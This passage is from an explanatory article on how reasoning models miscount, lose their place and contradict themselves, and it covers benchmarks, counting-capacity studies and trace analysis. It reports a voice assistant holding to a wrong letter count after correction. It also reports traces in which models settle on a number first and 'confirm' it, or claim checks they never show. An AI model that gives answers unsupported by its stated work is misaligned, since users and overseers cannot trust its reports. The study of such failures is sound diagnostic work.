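# How reasoning models fail at counting, index tracking and logical consistency, and how the failures are diagnosed from their traces

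## Counting, indexing and consistency in step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can solve very hard problems and still make elementary errors, such as miscounting items, losing their place in a list, or contradicting themselves. Because the steps are written out, a reader can often find the line where the work went wrong. Researchers use those lines to classify the errors and look for their causes.

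A widely shared example of the error comes from ChatGPT's Voice mode. On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which he asked the system how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, but the correct number is four. Landymore (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the system then spelled the word aloud correctly and added, "Those are three e's." Husk objected repeatedly, but the system still counted three after spelling out the four e's about five times.

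During the conversation the system named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk, saying that Voice was running GPT-Live-1, an older model that can hand a question to a stronger one but had not done so here. When Husk asked why a user's objection did not trigger the handover, the employee called that a "good point". Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) covered GPT-Live-1's release in July, about two months before the conversation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that a day after the release, the model answered Husk's question about "seventeen" with "two". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes the company's aim as natural conversation with reasoning going on in the background, which did not happen in the September video. The exchange is therefore a clear example of the error,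 but it does not measure what current reasoning models can do.

### Tokens, traces and state

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A word like "seventeen" may be one token or two, and the model receives each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary, without its letters. To count the e's, the model must either use what it learned about the spelling in training or write the word out so that each letter gets its own token. ChatGPT Voice spelled the word correctly, so it got past this obstacle but failed at the next one.

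Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next token from the tokens so far. The tokens pass through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is easy or hard to predict, so the model can perform only a limited number of sequential operations in each run.

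Chain of thought gets around that ceiling by having the model write intermediate steps before it answers, which spreads the work over many tokens. Users first elicited these steps by including worked examples in the prompt or simply asking the model to go step by step. Developers of reasoning models train the model to write a long series of steps unprompted, largely by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a program can check. The intermediate text is called the trace. Some providers show users only a summary of the trace, which differs from the text the model worked with.

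State means the values that must stay correct from step to step. When counting the e's in "seventeen", the state is the current letter position and the number of e's so far. An ordinary program keeps these values in variables and overwrites them, but a transformer has no equivalent. Later positions can use the network's activity at earlier ones, but information moves only upward through the layers, so a value computed in the top layers at one position cannot enter the bottom layers at the next unless the model writes it as a token. Once "count: 3" is in the trace, the next step can use it as input, so the trace serves as the model's working memory.

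This memory can fail in three ways. In a reading error, the model takes the wrong item from the input or from its own earlier text. In an update error, it has the right item and the right old value but writes the wrong new value. In a reporting error, the answer differs from the value in the trace. The "seventeen" exchange shows how much the diagnosis depends on what the model writes down. The system spelled the word correctly, so it read the letters correctly. But it never spoke a running count, so nobody can tell from the video whether it missed an e or counted four and reported three.

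### Wrong totals, wrong places and contradictions

A wrong total is a count that differs from the true number of items, and it is called an off-by-one error when the difference is one. Wrong totals are more likely on long inputs, especially when the number of items exceeds the model's counting capacity, which is the longest run of identical items for which its usual answer is correct.

In an indexing error, the model mixes up positions in a sequence. Its trace may skip an item, visit one twice, or give the fifth item's value for the fourth. The count can still be right if the skipped item would not have been counted.

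A contradiction occurs when two statements in a trace, or a trace and its answer, cannot both be true. A checker can spot one from the model's text alone, whereas recognising a wrong total or position generally requires comparing the trace with the input. A contradiction proves that at least one of the two statements is false, but not which one.

Errors in counting, indexing and consistency can all occur within a few lines. In an invented task, six boxes stand in a row, coloured red, blue, red, green, white and black, and a model is asked how many are red and what colour the fourth is. The correct answers are two and green. The model might write the following.

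| Line of the trace | True values | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Box 1 is red. Red so far: 1. | red, 1 | Correct |
| 2. Box 2 is blue. Red so far: 1. | blue, 1 | Correct |
| 3. Box 3 is red. Red so far: 1. | red, 2 | Wrong total: the colour is right, but the count did not go up |
| 4. Box 4 is white. Red so far: 1. | green, 2 | Wrong place: white is the colour of box 5 |
| 5. Box 5 is black. Red so far: 1. | white, 2 | Still one box ahead, as a result of line 4 |
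| Answer: one box is red, and the fourth is green. | two, green | Contradiction: line 4 has the fourth box as white |

Line 3 is the first wrong step, the earliest point at which the trace departs from a correct execution. It is an updating error, and it alone makes the final count wrong. Line 4 is a reading error that skips a box, but it doesn't change the total because neither the skipped box nor any box after it is red. Line 5 is false but contains no new mistake, since the model correctly moved on by one box from the wrong position. A checker who marked every false line would therefore find three errors, although only lines 3 and 4 introduce new ones.

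The answer, "The fourth is green", is correct, and anyone who graded only the answer would accept it, but it does not follow from the trace. Either the model went back to the list without writing that it did, or it never relied on line 4. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a right answer after a wrong trace is one reason to question whether it does.

The categories also overlap. Line 3 contradicts line 1 as well as the list, since two red boxes cannot make a count of one. In the "seventeen" exchange, the answer of three is likewise both a wrong total and inconsistent with the spelling the system had just given.

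### How often current models fail at simple tasks

Single failures like the one in Husk's video don't show how often models fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some text-only and some with an image. They published the benchmark on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

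It started from the kind of failure that people post on X and Reddit after each model release. The researchers collected 500 such prompts as a pilot set, sorted them by the single skill each one required, and then wrote new prompts for each skill. A new prompt had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge to answer, and startling when a leading model got it wrong. In one public example, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them (four). In another, it sees a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. This requires indexing at two levels, since the model has to keep its place among the words and within each word.

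Each prompt of this kind was the seed for a family of four prompts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the three variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, and the models worked without web search or code.

Two measures of success over repeated attempts matter here, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, independently on each attempt, then

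pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If p, the single-attempt score (pass@1), is 97%, then pass@4 is above 99.99% and pass^4 is 88.5%. Pass@k suits settings where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits those where every answer goes straight into use.

Kelly and colleagues take the pass^k measure from earlier work on AI agents and extend it to whole families of task variants, so a model has to be right on every variant across repeated runs. Faisal explains that a family earns credit under family pass^4 only if all 16 answers are correct, four attempts on each of the four prompts. The team sampled each prompt six times. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six answers is the share of the 15 possible groups of four that contain no error, so a prompt with five right answers out of six scores only one third.

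The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1, and all five solved every family at least once, for a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 scores were lower, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest of the five at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell outside the top five at 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

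The average of 85.8% is well below 97%, but far higher than chance errors would produce. If every answer failed independently at the same rate, a model with a pass@1 of 96% would get all 16 answers right in 0.96^16, or 52%, of families, and a model with 98% would do so in 72%. The actual scores are higher because the errors cluster. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 97 prompts out of 100 and always fails the other three has a pass@1 and a pass^4 of 97%.

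GPT-6.2 Astra's results show how strongly errors cluster. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and cleared 92.4% of families, whereas it would have cleared 70% if its errors were independent. The 2.2% of answers that were wrong all fell in the 7.6% of sets of 16 that were not perfect. An imperfect set therefore contained between four and five wrong answers on average, compared with barely more than one under independence. One prompt that fails on every attempt would produce about four or five wrong answers, and so would two prompts that fail half the time. Either way, most of the best model's wrong answers recur on particular tasks, which makes it worthwhile to search for causes.

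Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure rates therefore overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general. The results also do not show that models do worse than people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' pass@1. The raters did not answer each question 16 times, so their consistency over repeated attempts is unknown.

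Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest components were misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Perception errors are overrepresented, since only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images. When a model reports three steamless mugs instead of four, it may have lost count or it may never have made out the fourth mug, and the score does not distinguish the two. Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning before the answer helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This fits the second explanation, because further steps cannot recover an object the model did not register. Text-only tasks are better for studying counting and place-keeping because every item reaches the model as tokens.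 The benchmark has 228 such prompts, including 32 that require manipulating symbols strictly by rule.

Kelly and colleagues place recent mathematics at the other end of the range. Their examples are AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge reported the formalization in 2026 in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A proof search can fail any number of times and needs to succeed only once, as in pass@k, whereas in counting a single miscount in 16 answers is enough to fail a family under pass^4.

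## How far models count exactly, and what their wrong counts look like

### Letter counting and tokenization

Tokenization, which hides a word's letters from the model, is the usual explanation for errors like the one with "seventeen". If this is the main cause, giving each letter its own token should prevent most miscounts, and letters should be harder to count in words made of long tokens.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, counts letters better when each letter is a separate token. They generated random strings made of two letters, such as a and b, and asked the model how many a's each string contained. In one version the letters ran together, so the tokenizer merged neighbours into longer tokens. In another, separators forced each letter into its own token. On strings of 30 to 40 letters,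 separating the letters raised accuracy from 2% to 56% with chain of thought, but only from 6% to 8% without it, so separation helped little unless the model could also write out its steps. When letters were merged, every wrong answer was too low, and often zero. When they were separate, most wrong answers were too low by only one to three. Tokenization is clearly one cause of the errors but can't be the only one, because 44% of answers were still wrong with separate letters and chain of thought.

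The link between tokens and counting errors is weaker on ordinary words. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 words. The best model, GPT-4o, made at least one error in 17% of words, and most of the others made errors in more than half. Errors correlated modestly with the number of tokens in the word (0.14 to 0.30) and much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). Word frequency made almost no difference.

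Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, separated counting a letter from locating it. Seven models answered questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters with only a number. In the counting task, correctness correlated on average at −0.31 with the true count and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. Strings this short span few tokens, which limits how strong the correlation with token count could be. In the locating tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter (about −0.25). Long tokens seem to interfere more with locating a letter than with counting it.

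The newest evidence again favours tokenization as the explanation. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters could count the characters in a word. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on single-token words to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Many errors were off by one. For example, Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters in the ten-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

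Hidden letters alone don't explain these figures. A single-token word hides its letters most completely, yet the models got nearly all of those words right, perhaps because they had learned the lengths of common words. Words with more tokens are also usually longer and rarer, so a better comparison uses random strings of the same length as the English words. These strings break into shorter tokens (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for the English words). Across the whole benchmark, Larni and colleagues found a significant difference between English and random input in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random input was easier in 23 of them. This supports the tokenization explanation, but most comparisons showed no clear difference.

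A correct letter count may also involve no counting. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Larger models may have memorized the answer to a famous question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) documents that leading models of November 2025 gave the correct number of r's in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

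### Counting capacity

Using a sequence of identical, separated items tests counting without involving spelling or memorised words. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models the letter a, repeated with a comma and a space between items. They asked, "How many occurrences of "a" are in this sequence?" and told the models to return a single integer without explanation. They began with one item and added one at a time, up to a limit of 3,000, with one attempt at each length. The models had no tools, and only an exact answer counted as correct. Where possible, Dai and Fan set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely token at each step. They tested many models both with and without reasoning, making 296 measurements in total.

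Each measurement yields a series of right and wrong answers. The first error is a poor estimate of the limit, since it is usually an isolated slip: in 284 of the 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some greater length. Dai and Fan instead look for the length that best divides a mostly right stretch from a mostly wrong one. Suppose the series has n answers and a cut after the kth, with c₁ correct answers before the cut and c₂ after it. The two accuracy rates are then

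p₁ = c₁ / k  and  p₂ = c₂ / (n − k)

and the log-likelihood, which measures how well these rates fit the series, is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Counting capacity (CC) is the length at the cut with the highest log-likelihood ℓ(k), provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so Dai and Fan accept the cut only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than ln n over a single rate.

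In an invented example, a model is tested at 100 lengths and answers correctly at 48 of the first 50 and 4 of the last 50. A cut after 50 gives a log-likelihood of about −22, compared with −69 for a single accuracy rate of 52%. The improvement of 47 far exceeds ln 100 (4.6). If this is the best cut, CC is 50, even though the model made two errors up to that length and was right four times beyond it.

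The median CC was 50, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. No model came near the ceiling of 3,000. Of the 294 measurements with a fitted boundary, 256 ended in wrong answers, and the yearly medians come from these. In the other 38, the model used up its output allowance of 8,192 tokens, so those values are lower bounds.

| Release year | Measurements | Median CC | Median context window (tokens) |
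|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

Exact counting has improved more slowly than the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, has grown. From 2023 to 2026 the median CC rose 1.6-fold, while the window grew about 80-fold. The 2023 figure rests on only four models, but from 2024 to 2026 the median still only doubled while the window grew about eightfold.

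Newer models within a product line don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but Opus 4.7 stayed below 160. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol only 94. The catalogue doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show how far the current leading models can count.

### What happens at the limit

Exact counting usually breaks down over a short range. Dai and Fan rescanned ten models five times each around their limits and pooled the answers. Accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a stretch about one tenth as long as the model's CC. For Claude Fable 5, with a CC of 317, this drop occurred between 313 and 345 items. The repeated scans are better evidence of an abrupt collapse than the two-rate fit, because the fit would place a sharp boundary even in a gradual decline.

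Accuracy collapses too steeply for independent slips to explain it. If a model had the same small chance ε of losing count at every item and never recovered, its accuracy on n items would be (1 − ε)^n. A model that was right half the time at 317 items would then be right 80% of the time at 102 items and 20% of the time at 736. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell by the same 60 points over 32 items, so something must change near the limit.

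The wrong answers follow patterns. Errors of one to five items occur at every scale. In sequences of more than about a hundred items, some models are also off by a constant round amount, usually about 100 too many or too few, or 50 too few, so their answers still rise by one with each added item. In other cases, the model returns the same round number over a range of lengths. That answer is right for only one length, so a fixed guess cannot produce a high CC.

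Gemini 3.7 Flash gives the clearest example of a constant offset. Beyond its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, as when a model answers 197 for 297 items. To check whether the model was dropping the hundred as it wrote the number, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words and then as four separate digits, but misses of exactly 100 remained common in both formats. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right on 233 of 240 attempts, at lengths up to 479, so it was keeping track of the units even though it lost a hundred. Since Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, it may have already lost the hundred in its reasoning.

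Models can also copy only a limited number of items exactly. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call without counting it. The model with a CC of 89 copied up to 448 items exactly, and the one with a CC of 352 copied up to 420. Beyond those lengths, the first model duplicated items and the second left out whole blocks of them. An AI agent passing on a long run of repeated data could therefore alter it without warning.

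### Changing the symbol or the delimiter

How far a model can count can depend heavily on the symbols used, which would not happen if the model had a general counter. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Gemini 3.7 Flash counted about 350 with either delimiter.

To see how much of CC depends on the model, Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and delimiter, which they call encodings. They then split the variation in the logarithm of CC into three parts:

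log CC = average + model effect + encoding effect + remainder

Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance, and differences between encodings for 6%. The remaining 18% comes from random variation between scans and from encodings affecting some models more than others. An encoding can therefore change one model's CC severalfold and still have a small average effect. Replacing commas with section signs cut CC by at least two-thirds in five of the 16 models but changed it by no more than 6% in three others.

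The 77% also reflects the choice of models, whose median capacities ranged from 12 to 295. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% of the variance and the encoding for 30%. A CC value therefore describes a model with a particular encoding, and the encoding matters most when comparing models with similar capacities.

Within the 16 models, the number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the variation in log CC across encodings. For one model, using the section sign added only a tenth of a token per item but reduced capacity by three quarters.

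### How reliable a single measurement is

Scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, even with the same prompt and encoding. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave values from 290 to 394, and two scans of Claude Sonnet 5 gave 89 and 64. Dai and Fan therefore do not interpret differences of this size between models. The uncertainty matters less across the whole catalogue, where CC ranges from 2 to 627. Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. Five rescans of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that setting varied more than rescans of the nine models whose temperature can't be set.

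The prompt and output limit can also change what a scan measures. In the test of answer formats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting despite being told to give only the answer. A limit of 128 output tokens cut it off, and the fitted boundary was between 39 and 65. With 8,192 tokens, it reached at least 320. Dai and Fan tried only a few other prompts, and none raised CC above the level they got with their basic prompt. Turning reasoning on left the median unchanged.

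A model's name can also be a poor guide to which model is answering, as in the "seventeen" exchange. Dai and Fan scanned a reseller that offered models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. The models sold under the eight Claude names they scanned all had capacities of 460 to 480 and gave nearly identical wrong answers, although the real models' capacities ranged from 92 to 622. Those sold under the GPT and Grok names all had capacities of 44 to 46. The operator later confirmed that it served one Claude model under all the Claude names and one small OpenAI model under the others.

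### From identical items to ordinary lists

People rarely need to count a hundred identical letters, and the task has no landmarks, which are distinctive features of the input that help a model find its place again. A model can write "50 so far", but the fiftieth "a" looks the same as the next. Tasks with landmarks can be much easier. Claude Sonnet 5, whose CC was 89, followed chains of about 300 links between named words and applied 320 successive changes to a running total. A low CC does not mean that a model will fail at every long task.

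CC may still indicate how well models handle longer work. Dai and Fan compared it with estimates by METR, a research organisation, of how long a task each model can complete. The two were correlated at 0.74 across 24 models after controlling for general capability. Dai and Fan found this correlation while screening 66 benchmarks, and it remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. It is unclear whether CC improves predictions of how long a task a model can complete, and the correlation does not show that long tasks depend on counting itself.

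Ordinary lists are not necessarily easier to count, even though their items differ. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on counting the items in bracketed lists. The lists had 3 to 15 items, drawn from common English words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts and had to answer with one integer.

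Gemma 2 27B answered correctly on only 38% of the lists of common words, although Dai and Fan measured its CC for repeated a's as 21. They also tested six other open models at counts the models handled reliably with identical items. When these models had to count one symbol among distractors and answer immediately, their accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%. A model's CC therefore doesn't guarantee that it can count a real list of the same length.

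The seven models also failed in different ways. The even–odd gap in the table below is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points. The last three columns apply only to the kinds of list marked.

| Model | Even–odd gap | Wrong answers that were too low (common words) | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
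| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 | 46% | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +39 | 92% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 | 75% | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 | 94% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 | 11% | 86% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 | 95% | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 | 99% | 43% | 54% |

Qwen 2.5 32B often reported an odd list length as a nearby even number. With common words, it counted every 10-item list correctly but only 5% of 11-item lists, which it tended to report as 12. It tended to report 15-item lists as 14. OLMo 2 32B's accuracy did not differ reliably between even and odd lengths, and it answered with a few mid-sized numbers too often. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its count was almost always too low.

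These patterns can differ between models in the same family. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller relative of Gemma 2 27B, did better on odd lengths because it gave the same mid-sized number for many of the longer lists, and that number was sometimes correct. Some of the Qwen models' correct answers on even lengths may likewise come from a preference for even numbers, which would make their counting look better than it is.

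No single cause easily explains the results. Every model did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings used about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the idea that more tokens make counting harder. However, the random strings were also more distinctive, which may have made them easier to tell apart, so the comparison does not rule out every effect of tokenization. If attention spreads too thinly over a long list, accuracy should fall steadily with length, but that would not explain why a model does better on even lengths than on odd ones.

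Some of the error seems to arise when the model chooses its answer. Ait Hou and colleagues could usually recover the true count from the network's internal activity even when the answer was wrong. When they made three of the models list the items before answering, accuracy rose to 97–100%. The even–odd gap also persisted in two models when the question was how many arguments to pass to a software tool, so it can arise outside quiz-style questions. All seven models predate the 2026 releases, and the patterns may differ in newer ones.

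### Counting several words at once

A harder task requires several counts from the same text. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count one, three or six words in paragraphs from Wikipedia articles. They generated 20 tasks for each setting and gave each model five attempts at each task. The results below are pass@5 scores for the longer of the two paragraph lengths.

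| Model | One word | Three words | Six words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 65% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 15% | 5% |

Every score except o1's fell sharply between one word and six. A single wrong count was enough to fail an attempt. Pass@5 can also overstate accuracy on individual attempts. GPT-4o's 30% on six words means it solved 6 of the 20 tasks at least once, so between 6% and 30% of its individual attempts were correct.

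Although DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both reason before they answer, they scored far below o1. When Malek and colleagues raised the minimum text length from 150 to 2,000, with at least three words to count, o1's accuracy also fell below 40%. These results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the lengths at which they failed do not apply to current systems.

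Most of the models did worse at counting a single letter in a paragraph than at counting six words. In the longer paragraphs, o1 again scored 100%, but no other model exceeded 25%, and DeepSeek R1 solved none of the tasks. Tokenization obscures letters more than whole words, which may explain part of the difference. A letter also usually occurs many more times in a paragraph than a word does, so the model has to keep track of a much higher count.

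## What the written reasoning shows when a count fails

Because a wrong total shows only how far off a model was, Dai and Fan also read the traces of the reasoning models in their survey. Most of the traces with wrong totals contained no visible slip, such as a skipped item or a running total that failed to go up.

### Reading the traces

Dai and Fan took the traces from an archive of past replies kept by the service they used to run the models. The archive had reasoning text for 117 of the 122 measurements made with reasoning on. They took up to 16 replies per model, spaced evenly over the range of sequence lengths, and obtained 1,728 replies with traces, of which 697 were wrong. This proportion is not an error rate for ordinary use, because many of the sequences were longer than the model's counting capacity (CC).

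Dai and Fan classified all 697 wrong traces, along with 305 correct ones from near or above capacity. They recorded what strategy the model attempted, how it failed, and whether a reader could derive the answer from the visible text. They used a language model to help apply fixed criteria. They recomputed the totals from the individual labels and checked every quotation against the stored trace, but neither check would catch a wrong label. Some providers return only a summary of the trace, so the stored text may omit some of the model's work.

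| Group | What happens in the trace | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---:|
| Answer decoupled from the trace (104) | The model names a number first, then confirms it | 57 |
| | The model describes its checking but shows no work | 47 |
| Counting its own copy (247) | The model copies the sequence inaccurately and counts the copy | 26 |
| | A numbered list runs past the true end | 96 |
| | A numbered list stops at a round number | 125 |
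| Slips in genuine counts (151) | The model gets the size of the last block wrong | 95 |
| | The model applies a correct formula to a number it never measured | 56 |
| Failure to commit or deliver (195) | The model recounts until its output allowance runs out | 140 |
| | The model reaches a number that never appears in its reply | 55 |

### Three ways to miscount 37 items

Suppose a model counts 37 comma-separated a's in blocks of ten. It writes three full blocks, reaching 30, then counts the remaining seven as six and answers 36. The first wrong step in this classic off-by-one error is easy to find, but only 95 of the 697 wrong traces, about one in seven, failed by getting the last block wrong.

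The full blocks are easier because their size is set in advance. The model has to get the size of the last block and the number of full blocks from the input. If it wrote two full blocks instead of three, it would answer 27. Losing a block of one hundred in the same way would produce errors like those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which often answered exactly 100 too low.

Now suppose the model instead writes a numbered list ("1. a", "2. a" and so on) that should stop at 37 but continues to 44. Every line correctly adds one to the line before, but "38. a" is the natural continuation of "37. a" whatever the input contains. Only the decision to stop depends on the input, and to stop in the right place the model must already know roughly how many a's there are, which is what the list was supposed to determine.

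In 96 traces the list ran past the true end. One list reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it was "a simulation of counting to 1000" and that it still had to count the actual string. In another 125 traces the list stopped at a round number. Dai and Fan think this is how a reasoning model comes to give the same round answer for many different lengths. This cannot explain every preference for particular numbers, because Ait Hou and colleagues found that models also show such preferences when they answer without reasoning first. In the remaining 26 traces of this group, the model copied the sequence with a few items too many or too few and then counted the copy.

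A third model might use the rule that the number of items equals the number of commas plus one. The rule is correct, and 37 items have 36 commas, but if the model guesses that there are 39 commas, it answers 40. Dai and Fan found 56 traces of this kind, in which the model applied valid algebra to a number it had not obtained by counting. Counting 36 identical commas would not have been much easier than counting 37 identical a's.

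### Answers that do not follow from the trace

One real trace in the collection also gives 36 for 37 items, but it contains no last block to misread. The model's capacity was 119, so 37 items was well within its usual range. The trace contains the phrase "multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count, which now stands at 36", but shows no counting. An off-by-one answer is therefore weak evidence that the model slipped in an otherwise careful count. Dai and Fan put 47 traces in this category, although a trace could also look this way because the provider's summary left out the tally.

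In 57 traces the model stated a number before it had counted anything, and every later check gave the same number. For example, the model might count in groups, then count commas, and report 40 both times. This agreement adds little evidence that 40 is correct, because the same model wrote both checks after it had settled on that number.

Unlike the other failures, the 195 failures to commit or deliver include some whose traces contain the right number. In 140 of them, the model recounted in nearly identical passes until it reached the output limit, sometimes finding the correct total and then abandoning it. In the other 55, the model computed a number but left it out of the reply or lost it through a formatting fault. Dai and Fan score any reply without a readable integer as wrong, so the size of this group depends partly on their scoring rule and output limit.

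Above capacity, the median correct trace was about 2,100 tokens long. The median was about 2,700 for traces that ended in a wrong number and 6,400 for those that ended without any number. An unusually long trace is therefore a warning sign, although a harder sequence could cause both the extra length and the error.

Across all groups, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning in 434 of the 697 wrong traces (62%). Some broke off, some contradicted the model's answer, some contained no arithmetic, and some only confirmed a number the model had already chosen. Decoupled answers and failures to commit or deliver account for at most 299 of the 434, so in at least 135 the model did count something or at least set out a calculation.

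Models can also answer correctly without a complete written count. The collection includes 80 correct answers at lengths above the model's capacity, and 30 of them have no executed count in the trace. In another case, a model with a capacity of 132 received 198 items, gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Dai and Fan conclude that the total was available to the model without the written count. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since a model that guesses near the true length will sometimes be right, and this set includes only correct answers.

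The style of a trace does not help much in distinguishing a correct count from a wrong one. Several models used the same template for sequences they counted correctly and for slightly longer ones they got wrong.

### Long tasks with landmarks

These failures might mean that the models cannot carry out any long procedure reliably. To test this, Dai and Fan gave three of them four other tasks, under the same rules as the counting test:

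- **Lookup:** The model receives a table of words and numbers and must return one entry. It does not need to keep track of anything.
- **Pointer chain:** The prompt contains shuffled links of the form "one word points to another". The model follows them from word to word and returns the number attached to the last one.
- **Running total:** The model starts from a given number and applies a list of additions and subtractions in order.
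- **Automaton:** The prompt describes a machine with four states and the rules by which each input word moves it from one state to another. The model reads a series of words and reports the final state.

The answer never equalled the number of entries or steps, so the models could not solve a task by counting its lines. The table shows the longest version each model usually got right. A plus sign means the model was still usually right when the test ended.

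| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting identical items (CC) | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Lookup (table entries) | 1,000+ | 1,000+ | 1,000+ |
| Pointer chain (links) | 299 | 320+ | 320+ |
| Running total (changes) | 320+ | 320+ | 276 |
| Automaton (input words) | 320+ | 320+ | 320+ |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra could carry out about three times as many steps as the number of identical items they could count. Claude Sonnet 5 made some errors within its working range, where it was right on 94% of the pointer chains and 88% of the automaton problems, but a general inability to carry out long procedures cannot explain why it loses count at 89.

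Gemini 3.7 Flash adds little to this comparison. The test stopped at 320 steps, below the model's capacity of 352, and the model's running total broke down sooner than its count. The contrast between counting and the other sequential tasks is therefore based on two models.

A second task may interfere with counting even when the model can do that task reliably. Dai and Fan put a pointer chain and a run of a's in the same prompt and asked for both answers. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the chain correctly every time, but its average CC over five scans fell from 95 to 63. A control text of the same length lowered it only to 88. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no clear drop with the chain.

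### The landmark argument

Dai and Fan explain the difference between counting and the other sequential tasks by the landmarks in the input. Their argument has five steps:

1. Every item changes the total, and no single item records it. The model must therefore carry a running value through the sequence.
2. The model can carry this value in the network's internal activity or write it in the trace. The internal route works only up to a limited length.
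3. A written value extends that length only if the model can find the item at which it wrote the value, because it has to continue from the next one.
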